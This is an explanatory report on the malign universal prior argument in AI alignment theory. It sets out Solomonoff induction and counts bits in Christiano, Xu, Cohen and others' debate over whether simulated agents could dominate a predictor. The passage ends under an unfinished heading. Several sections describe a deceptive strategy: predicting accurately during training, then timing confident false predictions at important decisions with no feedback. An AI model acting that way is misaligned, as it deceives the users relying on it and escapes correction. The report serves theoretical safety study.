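# The malign universal prior argument and its bearing on program induction

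## Solomonoff induction and the worry about it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical recipe for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, gives short programs more weight than long ones, discards the programs that the data contradict and predicts with those that remain. No computer can carry it out in full, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it essentially solves the problem of formalising learning from experience.

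The malign universal prior argument is an objection to trusting such predictions. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), put it forward in a 2016 blog post. He argued that some of the short programs compute whole worlds containing intelligent beings who would have a motive to tamper with the predictions. People who know the mathematics well still disagree about whether this is a serious problem. Most of their disagreements are about bit counts, so this report explains the mathematics first.

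### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose the data arrive as a string of bits (zeros and ones). A program is also a finite string of bits, which a fixed machine reads and turns into output. The machine must be universal, meaning that with the right program it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Theorists usually pick a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, but for most purposes one can think of Python instead. The chosen machine or programming language is called the reference language.

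A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in that language. The description length of data is the length of the shortest program that prints them, called Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, but the shortest way to print the random digits is to spell them all out. A short program can also produce an endless and intricate stream. *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper on approximating Solomonoff's method, gives the example of a fluid dynamics simulation.

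The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length. The prior probability of a string x is then the summed weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the machine needs every bit of the program to finish printing x, so the sum does not count a program again when it is padded with junk. If we choose each bit of the machine's input by tossing a coin, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. The first ten tosses spell out a particular ten-bit program with probability 2^(−10). A program that is n bits longer than another has 2^(−n) times its weight, but no program has a weight of zero.

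Prediction conditions on the bits seen so far. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. The usual fix is to rescale them so that they add up to one (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*).

### A prediction by hand

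Take a made-up reference language in which four programs have the lengths below, and pretend that no other program's output starts with 0101.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 for ever | 8 bits | 0101 0101… | 16/4096 |
| B: print 01 twice, then 1 for ever | 10 bits | 0101 1111… | 4/4096 |
| C: print 0101 and its mirror image, repeat | 11 bits | 0101 1010… | 2/4096 |
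| D: repeat 01010 for ever | 12 bits | 0101 0010… | 1/4096 |

After 0101, all four programs still fit the data, with a total weight of 23/4096. A and D output 0 next and hold 17/23 of that weight, so the predictor assigns 74% to 0 and 26% to 1. If the next bit is 0, that rules out B and C. For the sixth bit, A outputs 1 and D outputs 0. The predictor assigns 1 a probability of 16/17, or 94%, without being given the alternating pattern in advance, because A fits the data so far and started with 16 times D's weight.

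Suppose a program E, 30 bits long, repeats 01 for a million bits and then prints only ones. It begins with about one four-millionth of A's weight. Since E agrees with A for the first million bits, observing those bits can't change the ratio between their weights. Programs like E affect the theory's predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of n. This probability is tiny, but it is larger after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that switches at a round number can be shorter.

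### What the theory promises, and what it cannot deliver

The guarantees depend on a property called dominance. If some program p prints the observed data x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−length(p)), however long x becomes. Similarly, for any computable hypothesis that gives only probabilities, M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis assigns to x, and the fraction is larger for simpler hypotheses.

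Dominance implies a limit on total error. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates the whole infinite sequence. If we add up the probability the predictor gives to the wrong bit at each step, the total over the whole sequence is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 times K. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 693. If we instead score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual bit, the total penalty is at most about K bits. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data from a random source, as long as some program can compute the source's probabilities. These bounds are strong, given that they require almost no assumptions about the data. But they limit only the sum of the errors, not when the errors occur, which matters a good deal to Christiano's argument.

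All of this depends on a reference language, and different languages make different things short. The standard reassurance is invariance, which means that description lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, whatever the data. This holds because a program in one language can be run in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, so the constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. But the constant can be big. With a 200-bit interpreter, the weights that two priors give to the same program can differ by a factor of 2^200. Neth points out that in a sufficiently odd language "ten zeros and then ones" is simpler than "zeros for ever", so a predictor using that language would predict a one after ten zeros. Such predictors eventually converge with more data, but they need not agree early on. Rathmanner and Hutter would rule out perverse languages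 by requiring a "natural" one, but they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

The universal prior is also uncomputable. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print something beginning with x, and no general method can distinguish a program that will eventually do so from one that never will. One can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how close it is. Practical work therefore uses approximations, such as methods that penalize programs for running time or that sum over a restricted family of models. Neth argues that these have a drawback, since computable approximations that start from different languages do not always converge, and convergence was the answer to the worry about the choice of language.

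### Whole universes as short programs

A program's weight depends only on its length, not on its running time or memory use. An instruction to repeat a step 10^100 times is shorter than one to repeat it an arbitrary forty-digit number of times, so it counts as simpler even though it takes far longer to run.

A program that computes a universe can therefore be short. It needs only the laws of physics and a starting state, however long it then runs. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, asks which program best predicts what a certain person will type next. One candidate simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning. The third needs far more computation, but it may well be the shortest, because the early universe is easier to describe than a planet full of people and objects. Xu's fourth candidate simulates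 a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

Suppose the data are a camera's pixels, turned into bits. The intended hypothesis, the program the camera's owner has in mind, computes our universe and reads off what the camera records. The physics may be short, but the program also needs a long pointer that specifies where in the universe to look. As Leon Lang notes in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a hypothesis about one's own observations has to contain the observer's place in space and time as well as the universe. If a universe holds 10^24 planets and nothing makes the Earth stand out, singling it out takes about 80 bits. Picking one second out of 14 billion years takes another 59. The program must also find the device and specify how light on the sensor becomes a string of bits. The full program is still far shorter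 than a raw copy of the footage, and it beats any ordinary compression program on a long enough recording, but other programs might be just as short.

### The worry

Some very short programs simulate worlds with simple laws for an immense time and print whatever happens at some easily described spot. Intelligent life may evolve in such a world and come to control much of it. Its members could work out their own physics, see that a short program would generate their world, and conclude that anyone who predicts with the universal prior gives some weight to that program's output. They could study what sort of civilisation uses the prior, and for which decisions, and then make the spot display the data a user has observed, such as our camera feed. Their program would then fit the data as well as the intended hypothesis does. When the user is about to base an important decision on the next prediction,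 the simulated beings would change the display so that the prediction pushes the decision their way.

Posts on this subject call these beings consequentialists because they choose actions for their consequences, but "simulated agents" is a plainer name. They differ in an important way from program E above, which uses some of its bits for an instruction to switch. The program that computes the agents' world contains no such instruction, because the switch follows from what the agents want.

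Xu's post, the best-known restatement of the argument, uses an analogy to explain why a short program might take such a detour. In a version of Python where the programmer has to type every letter of code ten times, the shortest way to write almost any sizeable program is to type only one command at tenfold length, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and to put the real program inside the quotation marks. The real program then loses any safety features of the tenfold language. A simulated world could serve the same function as the quotation marks.

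Christiano came to think his post was "pretty unclear". About five years later, in a comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, he retold it as a story about a civilisation that discovers a Turing machine with 22 states that reproduces its entire physics. The civilisation takes this as a hint that it may exist inside somebody's calculation of the universal prior, and uses a tiny fraction of its resources to influence the result. The debate has taken place more in blog posts than in journals. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. In one of them, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the argument had never made sense, for a simple reason that nobody had brought up in the earlier discussion.

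### Three claims under one name

A prior is malign when hypotheses controlled by simulated agents carry enough weight to distort important predictions for the agents' own ends. Important predictions here are ones that people would act on. A prior is not malign if it is merely inaccurate, or if the simulated agents always predict honestly. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a typical case in which people feed the predictor bits from a sensor and ask it what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, to get the answer without waiting.

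"The universal prior is malign" can mean claims of very different strength, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between them. The weakest claim is that programs containing scheming agents have some weight in the prior. This is close to trivial, because every program has some weight, including one that explicitly describes a scheming civilisation.

The claim that these programs dominate is much stronger. It means that after a long run of real data, they outweigh the intended hypothesis, or at least rival it, when an important decision is due. Whether they do depends on the difference in program length, measured in bits. If the agents' program is 20 bits longer than the intended one, it has about a millionth of the weight and does little harm, but if it is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the weight. Xu thinks it "quite likely" that agents control a non-trivial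 share of the prior in such cases, but the estimate rests on rough guesses about how many bits each program needs, and nobody has proved it.

One can accept dominance and still deny that it matters for systems people build. Charlie Steiner takes this position in the title of his 2022 post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu also allows that the problem might not be relevant in the real world, since the prior is so hard to compute. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) argues that uncomputability is a weak defence, because limiting the programs to some finite length and running time makes the predictor computable while preserving a similar error bound. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, goes further in her review of Xu's post. She thinks the danger has little to do with Solomonoff's formula and would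 threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which universes contain simulators, and frames its hypotheses as claims about its own stream of observations.

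## The argument step by step, counted in bits

Christiano's argument rests on comparing the lengths of two programs. Both print everything a camera has recorded so far, but they differ on the next prediction that someone will act on. If one program is ten bits shorter, it gets about 1,000 times the weight, which is enough to determine that prediction.

### What the two programs contain

The intended hypothesis needs bits for physics and for the pointer to the camera.

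The agents' program needs bits to specify a simple world and an output channel, such as one cell of a grid that the program reads at fixed intervals. In 2016 Christiano guessed that Turing machines with two to four internal states can probably run a physics rich enough for life. Specifying such a machine takes 14 to 35 bits by the usual way of counting machines with one tape and two symbols. The 22-state machine in his later story would take about 287 bits.

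The inhabitants of a world with life must also decide to influence the prior, and no line of the program makes them do so. If they do in only one such world in 1,000, singling out one of those worlds takes about 10 extra bits, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Christiano offered 1 in 1,000 as an illustration and thought the real odds were quite a bit higher.

A civilisation could even leave the decision to chance. If it commits to the project with a probability of 1%, it loses about 7 bits, which hardly matters if it has a comfortable lead. Suppose the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, which gives them 99.9% of the prediction. If they toss a coin and go ahead only on heads, they still have 99.8%.

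The agents must also choose which data to imitate. They cannot see the predictor or its camera, so they can only display one of the data streams that users of the prior might feed into it. If they pick at random from a million candidates, hitting on ours costs them about 20 bits. The two totals are therefore:

Intended hypothesis = physics + pointer

Agents' program = world + output channel + motive + choice of target

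In a 2018 discussion of a post by Vlad Mikulik, a commenter objected that choosing a target must cancel any advantage the agents have. To imitate our camera, the agents have to identify it, which the commenter thought should take as many bits as the whole intended hypothesis, plus the bits for the world, the channel and the motive. That would be correct if the agents chose from all possible data streams, but Christiano replied that they would choose only from the streams they want to influence. If one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, they save the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion, or about 50 bits. He added that the intended hypothesis also needs a universe that can support life, so those bits count against both hypotheses.

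Call the bits that the agents avoid in this way their savings. The choice of target then costs them physics + pointer − savings. When we subtract one total from the other, the physics and the pointer cancel:

Agents' program − intended hypothesis = world + output channel + motive − savings

If the result is negative, the agents' program is the shorter one.

### Mikulik's premise and conclusion

Mikulik's post, one of the ten listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, reduces the argument to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the intended generator (Mikulik's name for the intended hypothesis). The conclusion is that this program then contributes most of the string's prior probability.

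Shorter programs have more weight, so the conclusion follows almost automatically from the premise, and only the premise needs defending. Mikulik defends it without constructing an example. Programs in the universal prior have no limit on their running time, so a reasoner inside one could examine every possible civilisation before choosing a string to promote. If the intended generator is long, a reasoner and its goals could be described in fewer bits. Among so many possible reasoners, some will have goals that favour this particular string. Christiano's civilisations are a more concrete way to get the same result, because evolution produces the reasoner and the program doesn't have to describe it.

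This makes a case for "some strings" but doesn't establish whether our camera's recording is one of them. Mikulik found the case for some strings very plausible but doubted that it holds for most. Another commenter thought the recording couldn't be one of these strings, because if predicting a string is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should supply a short description of the string with no agents in it. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that if a robot relies on a certain camera, this raises the camera's importance but doesn't make its location any easier to describe than other locations on our planet. But he conceded that they might differ only over how simple is simple, since "all the action is in the additive constants". These constants are fixed numbers of bits, like the ones in the totals above. Theorists usually ignore them because they don't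 grow with the amount of data, but here they are the only thing left to argue about.

### The anthropic update

Christiano calls the main source of savings the anthropic update. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists and can observe anything. Agents who want influence can ignore every situation in which nobody bases an important decision on the universal prior. They can also ignore anyone whose version of the prior gives the agents' own world very little weight, since they have no hope of affecting that person's predictions.

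A world's weight in a predictor depends on the predictor's reference language. Suppose a world takes 100 bits to describe in one language and 300 bits in another. Its inhabitants have 2^200 times as much weight in a predictor that uses the first language, so they would put all their effort into imitating the data of people who use it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a good general strategy for such agents, which is to find a universe whose inhabitants use a version of the prior that gives the agents' own universe a very short description. Invariance doesn't prevent this, because the agents target the users whose language favours them.

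"The lexical update", a phrase from the title of a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer interstice, is a good name for this part of the reasoning because the agents infer a fact about language. If the agents' world has a noticeable weight in somebody's prior, that person probably writes programs in a language in which that world has a short description. In Christiano's later story, the civilisation's historians estimate that perhaps one civilisation in a million bases its universal prior on anything equivalent to Turing machines. Their civilisation saves 20 bits by concentrating on those that do.

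The intended hypothesis can't save bits this way. Its pointer picks out a place in a physical universe, but the program doesn't specify that anybody uses the data from that place. As Cole Wyeth notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the observations might as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. The people who built the predictor know that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer, but Solomonoff induction does not assume this, so the pointer needs bits to narrow the location from somewhere in the universe to a sensor on a machine that somebody relies on. The agents start with such sensors because they have no interest in other locations.

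Agents in another world can't out-predict a method that theorists regard as ideal when results are averaged over all possible strings, but Xu points out that they have no reason to try. It doesn't matter to them if they predict dust clouds very badly. Christiano considers all the data streams that people feed into a given version of the prior when they make important decisions, with each stream counted in proportion to its importance. No predictor can get a better average score on this collection than one that reproduces its actual distribution, which is what the agents are trying to do. So their share of the weight should tend to grow as the data come in. This is an average over all the users and doesn't guarantee anything about one particular user.

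### A ledger of guesses

Xu tried to put numbers on several of these entries. They are guesses, and Xu presents them as such.

Xu's sample world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In contests to write the shortest code, programmers have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu used the smallest figure because agents can concentrate on users whose language makes the agents' world short to describe. An eight-by-eight block of cells for the starting pattern adds 8 bytes, and an instruction such as "read this cell every so many steps" adds about 2, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's overall range for a world with agents and a channel they can use is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

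The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain of these. Xu supposes that at least one of the 2^64 possible patterns in an eight-by-eight block eventually leads to intelligent life. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself under slightly different rules, both of which fall far short of intelligent life.

As for savings, Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given civilisation, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest the agents, that saves another 10 bits. The table also includes Christiano's illustrative figure for the motive.

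| Entry | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World: rules and starting pattern | +112 | Xu, 14 bytes |
| Output channel | +16 | Xu, 2 bytes |
| Motive: inhabitants try to influence the prior | +10 | Christiano, 1 in 1,000 |
| The user's language suits the agents' world | −20 to −30 | Xu, 1 in a million to 1 in a billion |
| The decision is important | −10 | Xu, 1 in 1,000 |
| **Subtotal** | **+98 to +108** | |
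| The user's world also supports life | about −112 | Christiano's reply in 2018; he gave no figure |
| Somebody feeds these data to such a predictor at all | a saving of unknown size | no estimate |

On the subtotal alone, the agents' program is about 100 bits longer than the intended hypothesis, so it gets less than 10^-27 of that hypothesis's weight.

The next row changes the result because the agents ignore lifeless worlds when they look for targets. Most programs compute nothing of interest, and only a small share of the prior's weight belongs to worlds with life, around 2^(−112) if the shortest such worlds take about 112 bits. Ignoring the rest saves the agents about as many bits as it takes to specify their own world. It therefore matters little whether a world with life takes 80 bits or 8,000, since our own universe has to meet the same requirement. The agents' program still needs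 26 bits for the channel and the motive, against savings of 30 to 40 bits. It is therefore 4 to 14 bits shorter than the intended program and has 16 to 16,000 times its weight. Christiano's 2016 estimate was similar. He thought that, setting aside programs that do nothing interesting, the agents' share of the prior was plausibly more than one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to at most 20 to 30 bits.

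A lead of 4 to 14 bits is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. In a later exchange with Christiano, a critic of the argument estimated the motive at 20 bits (one civilisation in a million) instead of 10. Christiano called that fraction surprisingly low but not totally indefensible. This change alone moves the result to between 6 bits against the agents and 4 bits in their favour. The critic also doubted that agents could find out how their world's output works, and initially estimated the channel at 58 bits. With both changes, the agents' program falls 38 to 48 bits behind the intended hypothesis.

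The last row could outweigh all of this. Most places in a universe are not sensors attached to a predictor, so agents who look only for predictors should save many more bits. Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the agents' program must also specify our planet, but later accepted that they can leave out most of that pointer by considering only planets with life. If picking out the Earth takes 80 bits, and very few planets have anyone who uses the universal prior, the agents could save nearly all 80. Wyeth reduced the question to whether the physics of the agents' world takes more bits than a pointer to our planet and its predictor, and could not tell which is larger.

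Xu's other argument for a large number is less convincing. By the time somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision, the data will imply that the prior is in use, that the decision is important and which reference language the predictor has. Xu puts this at a megabyte or more of raw information, about 8 million bits, and infers that any program still in the running is at least that long. Specifying a civilisation would take at most 1,000 bytes, leaving almost the entire megabyte for details that make its members care about this decision. But a program can be much shorter than the data it prints, as the intended hypothesis is supposed to be. Truly random events in our history would make programs longer, but the agents would have to match most of those events too. Xu admits to "some cart-horse issues" with the figure, and it is better to leave it out of the count.

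### A program that makes the update without agents

The critic in that exchange also objected that if the anthropic update saves so many bits, a program could make the update directly. It would run through possible worlds, find the places where people use the universal prior for important decisions, and print the data those people feed in. This program would save the same bits as the agents, but it would contain nobody waiting to change the output. The critic estimated that it would take about 30 bits to specify, with a range of 18 to 100. The corresponding estimate for a program that goes through a civilisation was 96 bits, more than half of them for the output channel. If these figures are right, the harmless program has about 2^66 times the weight of the harmful one, and the prior is not malign.

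Christiano thought the direct program would need many more bits. To find people who use a particular prior, a program has to contain a description of that prior, and in a simple language this takes far more bits than describing the simplest worlds with life in them. The agents' program needs no such description because its inhabitants work out which priors people use by studying physics and simulating the history of other civilisations. He also argued that for anything a program might search for, advanced agents could build something that is easier to find. The critic replied that the agents' world has the same problem. A world in which a civilisation can flourish must support general computation, so worlds that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life.

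They ended with a clearer view of where they disagreed, but neither wrote out the programs. Christiano seems to be right that describing the prior adds to the bit count. But the number of bits it adds depends on the reference language, and might be small in a language with a convenient built-in way to refer to itself.

### Why the change of behaviour adds no length

Many people first object that a malign program must be longer than an honest one. They reason that if a program predicts correctly for a million bits and then starts to mislead, the same program without the switch to misleading would be shorter, and so have more weight.

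This objection works against program E in the earlier example, whose switch makes it 22 bits longer than program A, a difference it can never make up. But as Xu replies, the objection assumes that the malign behaviour is part of the code, and the agents' program has no such instruction. A programmer who wanted to prevent the change would have to add code, perhaps an instruction to recognise the critical moment and ignore the display from then on, so the honest version would be longer.

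However, not every civilisation that imitates a data stream will go on to falsify it. Christiano expected that some would "play it straight" and predict accurately for ever. Their programs are about as long as those of the civilisations that falsify the data, so the weight is divided between the two groups at the critical moment. The critic guessed that only one in 32 would falsify the data, and that the rest would keep matching it because they believed their own simulation would end if they stopped. On that guess, even if simulated civilisations of all kinds held nearly all the prior weight, the prediction would be off by only about 3%.

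### One wrong prediction within the error bound

Solomonoff's theorem limits the predictor's total error over an infinite sequence, but some arithmetic shows why that limit still allows this sort of sabotage.

Suppose the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the agents' program is 960 bits long, and no other program has much weight. The odds are then 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the agents' program. Both programs fit the recording perfectly, so these odds stay the same however long the recording is. Now suppose someone will base a decision on the next bit. The camera will record a 0, but the agents output a 1. The predictor then gives the true bit a probability of about 2^(−40).

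This error adds 40 bits of logarithmic loss, and the theorem's limit for the whole sequence is 1,000. The total stays within that limit even if we include the loss from learning to predict the camera. The recording up to that point has a prior probability of about 2^(−960), so the predictor had already lost about 960 bits, and the error brings the total to 1,000. If we instead add up the probabilities the predictor gave to wrong bits, the limit is about 693, and this error adds just under 1.

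If the user then sees that the next bit was 0, the agents' program no longer fits the data, and the intended hypothesis takes over. One review of Xu's post objects on this basis that a long enough period of training should remove the agents. With enough data, no computable method can predict better than Solomonoff induction, so agents who use their influence must lose it. A reply to the review points out that agents could misbehave only on important decisions where the user gets no feedback. They would make no mistakes during training, so training would not remove them. The reply also concedes that if users do get feedback on every important decision, and have time to recover from a catastrophe, the malignness of the prior isn't important.

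Feedback is missing in some ordinary cases. If someone asks a predictor what would happen under each of two plans and then carries out one of them, nobody checks the prediction about the other. A decision can also be irreversible, so the correct answer arrives too late to help.

The same review points out that the theorem assumes some program generates the data. But if people act on the predictions, the data depend partly on the predictor's output, and the predictor is uncomputable. There may then be no program that generates the data, and the limit on total error wouldn't apply. The reviewer concluded that agents in the prior are one result of a more general problem with predictors that are part of the world they predict, and that solving it would remove the agents. The reply expressed doubt about this, because the 40-bit arithmetic works just as well when the predictor has no influence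 on its data.

Wyeth gives a reason to worry less about the long run. A moment at which agents would want to intervene should have a short description, and few moments do. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, have a description of under 20 bits, so they make up at most about one in a thousand of the first billion moments. After a predictor has passed many such moments without interference, it should eventually learn that interference won't happen. But the description lengths of successive moments grow very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the possibility of interference could affect predictions for many years, particularly around important events.

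### Induction with a cut-off

In 2025 two commenters under Wyeth's post argued over what an error bound can exclude. One defended the computable version mentioned earlier, which gives equal weight to every program of some fixed length N that runs within some time limit T. This still favours simplicity. If a program uses only its first k bits, there are 2^(N−k) ways to fill in the rest, so together these copies have a 2^(−k) share of the total. The defender claimed that this version makes at most K bits' worth of mistakes relative to any predictor with a K-bit program that fits within the limits. The defender thought that an idea that looked so natural and robust would probably survive, and that Christiano's counterexample would fail once somebody tried to state it formally.

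The opponent accepted the bound but denied that it helps, arguing that programs with their own goals can predict extremely well on average, stay far below the bound, and still "time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully". Such programs could also give false answers about options the user is unlikely to choose, where nobody would find out. The opponent offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound excludes these programs. The defender answered that the bound covers the total expected error over all data points, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

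That answer is correct, but it doesn't meet the objection. The example with 1,000 and 960 bits works the same way under a cut-off if both programs fit within the limits, and a bound on the total error still allows one confident error at the worst possible moment.

But a time limit could change which programs are left. The opponent remarked that it will usually exclude an exact simulation of our universe, which takes far too much computation, so the intended hypothesis as Christiano described it would drop out. The remaining programs would be shortcuts, and one of them might be a more efficient learning program with goals of its own. This did not trouble the defender, since most of science outside particle physics consists of good approximations. The defender also doubted that running one general predictor inside another would ever be the shortest way to produce a forecast. The opponent thought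 it easily could be, because a full description of a moderately complex world may be longer than a program that learns about it.

The outcome matters for more than idealised predictors. *Proof idea*, an early sketch that its author asks readers not to take too seriously, treats Bayesian learning on recurrent neural networks as a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. Neither commenter gave an example of a program with goals that fits realistic limits and is shorter than the honest programs it competes with. The opponent showed only that the error bound would not rule one out.

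## Whether simulated agents could control what their program outputs

Counting 16 bits for an output channel in the agents' program assumes that the agents can find the channel and write to it. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also argued with Christiano over the bits needed for the channel and the motive, disputed this assumption in a 2021 reply to Christiano's post. He argued that beings inside a computation can't learn how it produces its output, so they couldn't steer the output even if they wanted to.

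### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen's model is a Turing machine with several tapes. The input tape supplies random bits. The machine computes by moving back and forth on its work tapes, reading and rewriting symbols. A simulated world and its inhabitants are a pattern of symbols on these tapes. The output tape is write-only, so the machine writes a bit, moves on and never reads it back. Cohen did not choose this design to help his case; *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines the universal prior with the same kind of machine, with a write-only, one-directional output tape.

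The machine follows a table of instructions. For each combination of internal state and symbols under the reading heads, the table lists what to write on the work tapes, where to move, which state comes next, and whether to write a 0, a 1 or nothing on the output tape. The last column is the output rule. If a programmer replaced every entry in it, the work tapes would still go through the same steps, so the inhabitants would have the same history and get the same result from every experiment. Nothing they observe can therefore be evidence for one output rule over another, even if they have worked out the rest of the table.

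Cohen gave an example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, where each tape holds zeros and ones. There are 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations of state and symbols, and the output rule has three options for each combination. There are therefore 3^80 possible rules, and picking out one of them takes about 127 bits. In Cohen's version of the prior, all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, so these rules are equally likely. Even if the inhabitants discovered that state 7 is responsible for the large-scale organisation of their world, they would have no reason to think that the machine writes most of its output in state 7.

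In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Marcus Hutter make the same point about models of the world in general. They argue that the physics inside a model never determines how the model's output depends on what happens there. The model must also specify that connection, which always takes extra bits.

### Whether guessing is reasonable

Christiano agrees that the agents can't observe the output rule. He has them guess, and adds to their program's length the bits needed to single out a case in which the guess is right. Cohen replied that sensible goal-directed agents don't treat uncertainty this way. If one option gives 0.9 for certain and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, such an agent takes the 0.9. It doesn't toss a coin and then act as if it had learned that the gamble will succeed. A civilisation deciding whether to try to control the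 output faces a similar choice with much worse odds, since it could use the same resources on something whose results it can see.

Cohen accepted that each departure from sensible behaviour might take only a few bits to specify, but he thought the story requires so many departures that the agents' goals would explain very little of what they do. The program might have to give its inhabitants a correct belief about the output channel that no evidence supports, and the instruction to do so would take bits. Cohen and Hutter add that the agents would have to be immune to "concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense".

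Cohen conceded that the agents could infer one thing. If they assume that somebody is using their program to make predictions, its output so far must match some real stream of data. He thought this gave them a reason not to interfere, since any change might spoil the match. He also argued that the output probably comes from complicated parts of their world, because a simpler machine could print the same bits if they came from one simple spot. The agents therefore couldn't just set aside an unimportant part of their universe for the project, and would have to alter things that the rest of their society cares about. Asked to do this himself, Cohen could think of nothing better than to live in a way that showed any watchers that virtue is rewarded.

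The argument about simple spots is weaker than it looks because a civilisation can put very complicated contents in an easily described place. A simpler machine that read the same spot in an uninhabited world would print something else.

Christiano replied to the advice to leave everything alone by saying that he has a different situation in mind, in which the program hasn't printed anything yet. The intended hypothesis also prints nothing until somebody builds the camera, so there is no match to spoil before the output begins.

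### A camera needs an output rule too

Christiano's main reply was that none of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example reads a camera on Earth. If our physics were the Game of Life, a recording on a hard drive would be a pattern of magnetisation in an object that is made of vast numbers of cells and moves across the grid. An instruction such as "in state 23, write a 0" could not extract the recording. The programmer would have to add many states so that the machine could find the drive, follow it and decode its contents.

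We therefore have to compare all the ways of adding states to a machine so that it reads data from its world. Most of them produce garbage. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of them read one particular camera, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that encodes its message in such events would then get 2^400 times as much weight as the camera.

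A beacon is anything the agents build so that a simple output rule will pick up their data. Christiano's examples include star-sized clumps of matter arranged to spell out the bits, signals sent to infinity at unprecedented energies, and a quadrillion cameras. In the Game of Life, the agents could make one cell display the data over consecutive steps, which is much easier to read than a hard drive. They could choose a cell in the region where the starting pattern was, because more short programs refer to that region than to an arbitrary distant one.

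They can also use more than one beacon. If they copy the data to twice as many places, they roughly double the number of rules of many kinds that will read it. The 127-bit penalty is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, because it is the penalty for hitting one rule exactly. If a set of beacons works under one rule in a million, the penalty is 20 bits, however many rules there are in total.

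In a more abstract version of his objection, Cohen argued that agents who know only the probabilities of the possible output rules cannot guess better than those probabilities allow, however intelligent they are. Christiano accepted this, but pointed out that the camera's builders knew nothing about the output rule either, and were not even trying to make their data easy to read. Cohen's result limits how much weight the agents can reach, but does not show that they reach less than the camera does.

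Beacons have some disadvantages. Christiano noted that a camera on Earth comes earlier in history, in a world where less is going on, so a rule like "find something interesting and read it" might find the camera first. He tentatively concluded that this effect is small if the agents devote a larger share of their universe to beacons than we devote to cameras, and keep them running for a larger share of history.

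### Getting the bits the wrong way round

Cohen also pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. He asked how agents who care only about whether the next output bit is a 1 could have any reason to prefer one action to another.

The agents want a 1 to come after one particular string. Suppose the camera has recorded 010011 and the agents want the next prediction to be 1. They send 0100111 as light pulses, using one colour for 1 and another for 0. If the machine reads the colours as they intended, it prints 0100111. If it reads them the other way round, it prints 1011000, which conflicts with the camera's recording from the first bit, so the predictor will have discarded that program long before the important prediction. Guessing wrongly how the machine reads the colours can therefore waste a beacon, but it can't push the prediction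 in the wrong direction.

The ambiguity puts the simulated agents at a one-bit disadvantage, because only half of the programs read the colours correctly. The intended hypothesis has the same disadvantage, since its program must also specify which voltage or magnetic direction counts as a 1, so this part of Cohen's objection does not change the comparison.

Much of the confusion between Cohen and Christiano arose because they pictured the agents' situation differently. Cohen imagined agents who live in one machine and wonder what it prints. Christiano imagined the same agents living in every machine that computes their world, with each machine using a different output rule. Whatever the agents do happens in all these machines at once, and they succeed if the machines that print the right string have enough combined weight. Cohen agreed that the two pictures should give the same probabilities,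 but Christiano's makes it easier to see how agents could have an effect without knowing which machine they are in.

### Trying with a probability of 1%

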